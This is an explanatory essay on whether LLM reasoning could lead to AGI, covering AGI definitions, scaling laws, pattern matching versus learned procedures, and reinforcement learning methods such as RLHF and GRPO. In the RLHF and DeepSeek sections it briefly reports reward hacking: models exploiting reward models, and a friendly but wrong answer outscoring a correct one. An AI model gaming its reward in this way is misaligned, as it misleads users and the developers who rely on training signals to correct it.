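# Could reasoning in large language models generalise into AGI, and can anyone forecast when?

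## What general reasoning means and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which now also write software, solve mathematics problems and carry out tasks with many steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about whether the methods behind language models lead to AGI, and much of the disagreement is about reasoning. When a model solves a problem, it may have worked it out or matched it to one of many similar problems in its training text.

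In June 2024 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish, divided the disagreement into three questions. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* put them roughly like this:

- Is there a real limit on reasoning in language models, or only the appearance of one?
- If the limit is real, would scale (larger models, more data, more computing power) remove it?
- If scale would not remove it, could tools and other software get round it?

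When to expect AGI depends on the answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just argued in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, that further scaling would bring existing systems to human level, and that software able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027. François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles to test reasoning on new problems, held that language models match patterns and that no amount of scaling would enable them to do that job. If Aschenbrenner is right, a forecaster can estimate a date by extending the trend in computing power. If scaling has a limit but tools can overcome it, the date depends on engineering, including how quickly and cheaply a model can use its tools. If neither scaling nor tools are enough, AGI requires at least one significant breakthrough, whose date can't be predicted from trends in model size.

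One commenter under the post objected that a real limit would mostly widen the range of dates, because whoever found the missing idea might get powerful results from smaller, cheaper systems sooner than the scaling trend implies. That is a fair point, and it means that a fundamental limit in language models would not necessarily mean AGI is far off.

The post appeared three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, an early example of the reasoning models described below. Its author later added a note that findings about o1-preview should significantly increase readers' confidence that language models can reason generally.

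### Definitions that disagree

The post defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, combined with the ability to do so in novel situations. A pocket calculator has something like the first ability but is useless outside arithmetic. The post calls this definition incomplete and open to dispute, and notes that other writers use "planning" mainly for the step-by-step part, while Chollet uses "intelligence" mainly for the part about novelty.

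*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's starting knowledge, how much practice it gets, and how far the test situations differ from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that nobody disclosed in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this measure.

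He left skill itself out of the definition because developers can raise a program's skill at one task without improving its ability to handle others. For example, a program could store a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a video game and, in any new situation, play the move stored for the closest match. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but adding more would not help it cope with a different game. *On the Measure of Intelligence* is about intelligence in general. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the latest version of the ARC tests, uses the same idea to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

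OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and sets no condition on how the systems acquired their skill.

A system could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter but not the one in *ARC-AGI-3*. Suppose a company trains a model on one occupation after another, with a million worked examples for each, until the model outperforms people at most paid work. That model is AGI under the charter's definition. Then a new occupation appears, such as handling insurance claims for a type of vehicle that did not exist last year. Human clerks learn it in a week from a few dozen cases, but the model needs another million examples. The model is not AGI under the *ARC-AGI-3* definition, because it does not acquire skills as efficiently as a human.

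ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC tests, accepts that consequence. It calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. Someone who wants to know when the labour market will change might reply that the company's model is what matters, however much it cost to train. The two definitions may also differ less in practice than on paper, because much paid work consists of learning things that have only recently appeared.

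Other definitions mix the two approaches. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade systems by levels of AGI and reserve "Competent AGI" for those at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. This is a test of capability, but the tasks include learning new skills, so the company's model might or might not qualify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the score. The ten include on-the-spot reasoning about novel problems and lasting storage of new memories, so a flawless general reasoner that could not store new memories would fall short of AGI.

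Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that such definitions measure different quantities, and that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself settle which one should be called AGI. The paper's scores for each definition are one person's judgement, which nobody else has yet checked, but the argument about different quantities does not depend on them. A forecast of AGI therefore depends on which definition it uses. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, notes that definitions vary and describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, which is close to the everyday sense given at the start.

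### How a model comes to answer a word problem

Developers build language models in stages, and people who argue about "scaling" often mean different stages. An arithmetic problem can show what each stage contributes: *A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 rolls. How many rolls are left?* The answer is 25.

**Pretraining** comes first and gives a model most of the knowledge and skills it can use. Developers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next a little more probable. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is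 about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 0.11 for 90%. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. After the question about the baker, it may well produce "25", but it may also produce another question about a baker, because exercise sheets list one question after another. Pretraining favours the correct answer only to the extent that text of that kind usually contains it.

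**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** makes the model behave more like an assistant. Reinforcement learning means letting a system try things, scoring the attempts, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the standard formula, if one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that the reward model scores highly. When asked about the baker, it now replies with an answer instead of a second exercise. But the reward model predicts which answer people prefer, and that may not be the correct one. If the people who compared answers did not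 check the arithmetic, a friendly, well-organised reply with the wrong answer, 35, could score higher than a curt reply with the correct answer, 25.

**Chain of thought** is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, such as "7 × 12 = 84 rolls baked; 84 − 59 = 25 rolls left." It helps because a model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that answers immediately has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything. Once it has written "84", it only has to subtract. Developers can get a chain of thought by asking for one, training on worked solutions, or using reinforcement learning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind these models, are capable of general reasoning in principle when they write out intermediate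 steps. This work does not establish whether training on text teaches a model to reason that way.

**Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards** (RLVR in papers, where the V stands for "verifiable") replaces the reward model with a test. For the baker problem, a short program compares the final number with 25 and scores a match 1 and anything else 0. Suppose the model writes eight attempts and three of them reach 25. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average score of 0.375 from each attempt's score, which gives +0.625 for correct attempts and −0.375 for wrong ones. After some rescaling, the software makes the model more likely to write the correct attempts and less likely to write the wrong ones. Since only the final number counts, an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out still scores 1. Some developers therefore also train models to score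 each step.

The method needs checkable tasks, meaning those with an answer key or an automatic test, such as mathematics and much of programming. Messy tasks, such as choosing a business strategy, are open-ended or depend on judgement, and nobody can write a short program to mark them. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought.

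A **scaffold**, or harness, is the software around a finished model, and it can supply tools, memory and repeated calls to the model. In the baker problem, the model can write a request to calculate 7 × 12 − 59. The scaffold runs the calculation and inserts the result, 25, into the text that the model continues from. It could also call the model a second time to check the answer. None of this changes the model's parameters. Each request takes time, because the model has to write it out, wait and process the result, and the LessWrong post treated that delay as a serious constraint on how far tools could make up for weak reasoning. In this example, the model chose the calculation and a different program carried it out. A forecast of AGI concerns what the whole system can do, but anyone asking whether language models themselves have a limit needs to separate the model's work from that of the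 other programs.

### How new is a new problem?

The definition of general reasoning and the worry about pattern-matching both depend on problems being unlike the training data, which is a matter of degree. If the baker fills 8 trays instead of 7, the problem has hardly changed. Adding the price of flour, which doesn't affect the answer, changes it slightly more. Using an invented number system, with the rules given in the question, changes it further still.

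Chollet described a scale of this kind. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position is at the bottom. It does not generalise, because it has already covered every position it could face. Local generalisation, the next level, means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a family of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he gave humans, and possibly other intelligent species, as the only examples.

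Placing a problem on this scale is hard when the training data includes a large share of everything people have written. A question that seems original to its author may closely resemble something in the data. Chollet also distinguishes problems that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Developers who know what a test contains can build the solution into the system or train it on thousands of similar examples, and the score then at least partly reflects their own ingenuity.

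People are not fully general reasoners either, at least without tools. The LessWrong post gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules but is extremely hard to play in one's head. Chollet adds multiplying ten-digit numbers and solving four-dimensional puzzles. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that definitions of AGI built on it are inconsistent. Chollet concludes more mildly that human abilities are specialised, but that we can sensibly measure machines only on the range of tasks that matter to humans. On that view, a model's failure at seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe would reveal little about its reasoning, much less than a failure at a new kind of puzzle that most people solve in a minute.

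Forecasters also need measures they can plot against time, and two are especially common. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It puts models on one scale, so forecasters can follow progress over a longer period than a single benchmark usually allows. Both measures track skill at tasks, and neither directly measures how efficiently a system learns a new one, so a rise in either is better evidence about AGI in OpenAI's sense than in Chollet's.

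## What training larger models on more text can and cannot give

The argument that scale alone could lead to AGI starts from the fact that when developers pretrain a larger model on more text, its loss falls by a roughly predictable amount. The loss is the penalty from the previous section, averaged over many tokens. It measures how well the model predicts text, so the argument also depends on lower loss bringing better reasoning, which is much harder to establish.

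### The scaling law for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because most sentences could continue in several ways.
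- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. The larger a and b are, the faster the loss falls.

Everything above E is the reducible loss. The first published constants were slightly wrong, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

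With those constants, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens has a size term of 0.16 and a data term of 0.15, for a total loss of 2.13. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A developer with ten times as much computing power gets the lowest loss by multiplying both N and D by about 3.2, the square root of ten. The two terms then fall to about 0.11 and 0.10, and the total loss to 2.03. This cuts the reducible loss by a third but the total loss by only 5%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct token rises from about 12% to 13%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16%.

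An older formula gives a different figure, 11%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss was proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11%. Their formula has no floor E, so this is 11% of the whole loss, not of the reducible part. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies get an exponent near 0.05 when they leave out the floor. Without a floor, the formula implies that enough computing power would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten out first.

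The two teams also disagreed about how to use extra computing power. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used the same amount of computing power but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Under the corrected formula, the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for ten times as much text.

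OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by extending a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that the same training runs can support widely different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs and searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method returned. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146.

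These findings are compatible because the curve is so flat. In the worked example, ten times the computing power changed the loss by only 0.1, so a forecast can be nearly right about the loss and badly wrong about the computing power needed to reach it. Anyone who dates AGI by the computing power it requires has to predict that computing power, which is harder than predicting the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the range that researchers have tested, which seems right to me only in the sense that no theorem guarantees the laws will hold beyond that range.

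### Why better prediction might require procedures

There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. A model could store every answer, or it could learn one procedure that also works for pairs missing from its training text. Parameters are limited and the text is varied, so training may favour the procedure, which needs fewer parameters to predict the answers. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, presents this argument in a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer says that the most efficient compression of a physics textbook is an understanding of the physics. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internals.

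One weakness of the argument is that loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them require much reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a multi-step calculation, and a model improves from giving those tokens a probability of 10% to giving them 90%. The model would be far more useful for those calculations, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.002, roughly a fiftieth of the reduction from the tenfold increase in computing power described above. A developer could get the same reduction from slightly better guesses about names and common phrases, so it is impossible to tell from the loss curve alone which skills a model has gained. Whether such skills appear suddenly as models grow is a separate dispute about measurement.

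Patel's sceptic argues that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that someone who merely knows relativity is not more intelligent for it. If the training process, rather than the finished model, did the work of compressing the text, the model may hold the results without being able to produce new ones. This objection matters more for Chollet's definition of AGI, the efficient learning of new skills, than for OpenAI's.

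### Learned procedures or matched patterns

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. For each model they chose 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They then used an influence function to estimate how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. An influence function is a mathematical approximation, which they needed because retraining a model without each document would have taken far too much computation.

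If the models had looked up their mathematical answers, documents containing those answers should have ranked among the most influential. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematics questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Text showing how to do the calculation did rank highly. Documents with a formula or program for finding a slope appeared in the larger model's top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

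This is good evidence against simple lookup, although the sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, and could have missed the most influential documents for the mathematics questions. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the intermediate steps, and the documents with those answers did not rank highly. A more important limit for AGI is that the same documents mostly influenced only questions within one task. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations, so in Chollet's terms the study found local generalisation.

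In the 2023 paper *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues identified a procedure that a network had learned. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve examples it has not seen. They trained a very small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, and showed it 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon answered those pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After much more training, it solved nearly all of the unseen pairs too. The researchers examined the network and found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle. This procedure had been forming gradually before the network's accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped.

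So training can replace a memorised table with a method. But the network was trained on a tiny set of examples thousands of times, under a penalty that discouraged large parameters, whereas a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times. Patel's sceptic adds that a child who learns that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a network has to be trained on the same idea many times in many contexts.

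The best-known evidence for shallow matching comes from *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. They tested models on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew longer. The researchers also trained GPT-3 extensively on multiplication. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training examples but failed on larger ones, even when the examples showed every step. Correct answers were more common when parts of the calculation had appeared in the training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were combining remembered fragments, and that small errors compounded as the number of steps grew.

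In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, by then a tiny model, on multiplication with written steps, and gradually removed the steps from the examples. It learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on the same model failed beyond four digits. The architecture therefore had not caused that failure. The result is less informative about the failure on problems larger than those in training, which *Faith and Fate* also reported, because Deng and colleagues trained their model on problems of the size they tested.

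Models can learn real procedures, but they can also rely on fragments that fail when a problem gets longer, so neither "it reasons" nor "it matches patterns" fully describes what they do. Which they do seems to depend on the task, the examples and the training method.

### What a transformer can compute

Some limits don't depend on training. One appears when a model must read a list of swaps, such as cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, and work out where each of five cups in a row ends up. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, however long the list is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this confines a single pass to problems that very shallow circuits can solve. If a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept is true, tracking the cups through an arbitrarily long list is not one of those problems. A larger model with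 more layers can handle a longer list, but some lists will still be too long for it to track in a single pass.

A chain of thought removes this limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each step involves only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, with a number of steps proportional to the length of the problem, a transformer can follow any process that has a fixed set of states, like the cups. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most of the calculations people use computers for.

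These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. For example, the limit on a single pass doesn't rule out multiplication, yet ordinary training failed to teach it. A small model learned it once the researchers changed how they presented the examples.

### The argument that text will run out

Patel's sceptic accepts that loss falls with scale but argues that there isn't enough text to keep scaling. He estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 operations of training. At 20 tokens per parameter, that implies about 6 × 10^17 tokens, or 400,000 times Chinchilla's training data. The sceptic puts the shortfall at a factor of 100,000. He says no plausible gain in efficiency would close that gap, and reusing the same text gives only a modest one-off benefit. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes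 over the same text were almost as useful as new text, but further passes gradually lost their value.

The believer answers that models can generate their own training data. If a model solves even one hard problem in a hundred, developers can train it on the successful attempts, and its success rate rises. The model only has to be better at checking answers than at producing them. The sceptic replies that nobody has shown that such methods increase a model's underlying abilities. That was a fair reply in December 2023, and what reinforcement learning has added since is now one of the main disputes in the field. Patel himself gave a 70% probability that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040.

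The estimate of 10^35 is the weakest part of the sceptic's case. Patel calls the scaling curves behind it "handwavy", and the estimate assumes that a model must learn to write papers by imitating whole papers accurately enough. If better algorithms or other kinds of training reduce the requirement, the shortage of text shrinks too. The square-root relationship between text and computing power is better supported, so a developer who keeps following Chinchilla scaling will eventually need more text than people have written.

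Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training, can help in two ways. First, a language model can reword existing passages, which gets more out of the text but adds no facts to it. In a test that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI described in its 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model, a model trained on ten rewritten versions scored about 29% on short factual questions, against about 24% for one trained on ten passes over the original. Second, models can generate proofs and programs, which can add something new because software can check them and developers can discard the failures. Messy tasks have no such check, so synthetic data relieves the shortage least there.

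### Pretraining gains from 2023 to 2026

For a while, pretraining seemed to stall. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model, in February 2025 to general disappointment, then used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, gave two reasons to see this as a pause. Companies had run short of chips, and continuing the earlier trend would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. They had also found cheaper ways to improve models, chiefly the training that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

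In November 2026 OpenAI published previously secret figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's base models. OpenAI measured it on some of its internal code that it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the worked example.

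| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive chain of thought |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | "further transformative capabilities" |

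The probabilities in the table are calculated from the losses in the same way as before. OpenAI attributes most of a steep improvement in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. This breakdown does not show how much of the improvement came from synthetic data.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what it did after pretraining. If so, people who said in 2025 that pretraining had stopped producing gains were describing a real slowdown, but were wrong to expect it to last.

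The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve in the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens during this period. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some improvement if it wasn't corrected for. Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, using the same test data and tokens. That score is close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least two companies have reached this range.

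The link between loss and ability is less certain than the loss figures themselves. OpenAI matched skills to losses after seeing both, and Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He names no particular ability in his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, so it is hard to test. The models that solved the mathematics problems may also have improved for reasons other than pretraining. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A base model gets a lower loss when it correctly predicts text that repeats a popular misconception.

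Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss, and that nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on this data. He expects that, as models approach that minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. That could happen if the remaining errors are mostly in the rare tokens that depend on difficult reasoning, as in the one-in-a-thousand example. They could equally be in arbitrary details, such as the names programmers give to variables, and then further pretraining would add little intelligence.

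## What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting text, but its finished models became far better at mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference, partly because it makes models more accurate and makes longer chains of thought useful enough to justify the extra computation. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to reason or makes them more reliable at using what they learned in pretraining. The answer matters for forecasts of AGI because a method that only brings out existing ability will stop helping once models are using all of that ability.

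### Rewarding what people prefer

Most developers' versions of RLHF descend from a recipe that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to score answers from these rankings. For each pair of answers, its penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the contractor's choice. The penalty was 0.13 if it scored the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored that answer 2 points below.

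In the last stage, the language model wrote answers and training pushed it towards those with a high value of

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to that answer.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before reinforcement learning began.
- β sets the price of moving away from the starting model.

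The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the model's answers. If β is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to write a certain answer, that answer loses 0.3 points. The reward model was trained on answers that resemble the starting model's, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Without a penalty, the language model can drift towards odd text that scores highly without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

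If training maximised this quantity perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β), so RLHF reweights answers that the model could already give. In the example of the baker's rolls, suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of a curt reply with the right answer, 25, and a 40% chance of a friendly reply with the wrong answer, 35. If the reward model gives them 1 and 2 points, and β is 0.5, the friendly reply's probability rises to 83%. If the reward model scored the arithmetic instead and swapped the points, the correct reply's probability would rise to 92%. RLHF can therefore improve reasoning, but only as far as the reward model scores good reasoning above bad.

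The contractors in the GPT-3 experiment preferred the largest trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The small model probably didn't know more or calculate better, but it did what the prompt asked, which GPT-3 often failed to do. The training lowered accuracy on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, although Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

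OpenAI later compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of exams designed for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. RLHF also made the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers a worse guide to whether they were correct. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for long written working, where the next kind of reinforcement learning had its largest effect.

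### Rewarding answers that pass a check

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and its scores in mathematics and programming surprised many forecasters. The company published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more computation per answer, but kept the details of its method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

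DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and using no worked solutions. One training step went like this:

1. The software picked 32 questions, for example in mathematics or programming.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, with its reasoning and its final answer in separately marked places.
3. A program checked each final answer, and added a reward for the correct layout.
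4. The software made attempts that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The earlier example with the baker's rolls left out the rescaling. In full, an attempt with score r has an advantage, which sets how strongly training favours it, of

A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

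If 2 attempts in a group of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, ignoring the reward for layout. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computation. Like PPO, it limits how far one update can move the model, and DeepSeek also kept a small KL penalty.

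DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training. R1-Zero, trained with checkable rewards alone, improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. When the model answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted, accuracy reached 86.7%.

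Nobody had shown R1-Zero how to lay out its reasoning, yet during training its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek described an "aha moment" when the word "wait" suddenly became common in these checks. Later in 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already corrected itself in this way before any reinforcement learning. They also argued that the usual form of GRPO artificially lengthens chains of thought because it spreads the penalty for a wrong attempt over all the attempt's tokens, so a long wrong attempt is penalised less per token than a short one.

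R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and at general questions. DeepSeek therefore built its main model, R1, in several stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and then trained the model to imitate selected good answers, including ordinary writing. A final round of 1,700 steps combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used those models' rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

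### New skill or brought-out skill

If all 8 attempts at a question fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time (1 − 0.999^8), so it takes about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get a success to reinforce. At a success rate of one in a billion, training would almost never produce one. This is the main reason to suspect that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a base model can already do.

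Researchers test that suspicion with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts therefore has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. A large k shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, while k = 1 shows how reliably it does so.

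Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 2% of the time, giving it a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. If reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate on one problem to 90% but narrows its outputs to approaches that never solve the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@100 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models, across several model families and training methods, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the kinds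 of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from their base models and could not go beyond them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distil from.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. But when Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for some of the hardest problems, they found at least one sound chain for most of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

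The value of a high pass@100 is unclear, because someone with 100 answers and no way to check them does not know which one is right. Taking the most common answer helps up to a point. *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, gives the example of Google's Minerva model, whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% this way but stopped improving before 100 samples. For most users, a model that goes from solving a problem 2% of the time to 90% has gained an ability, wherever that ability came from.

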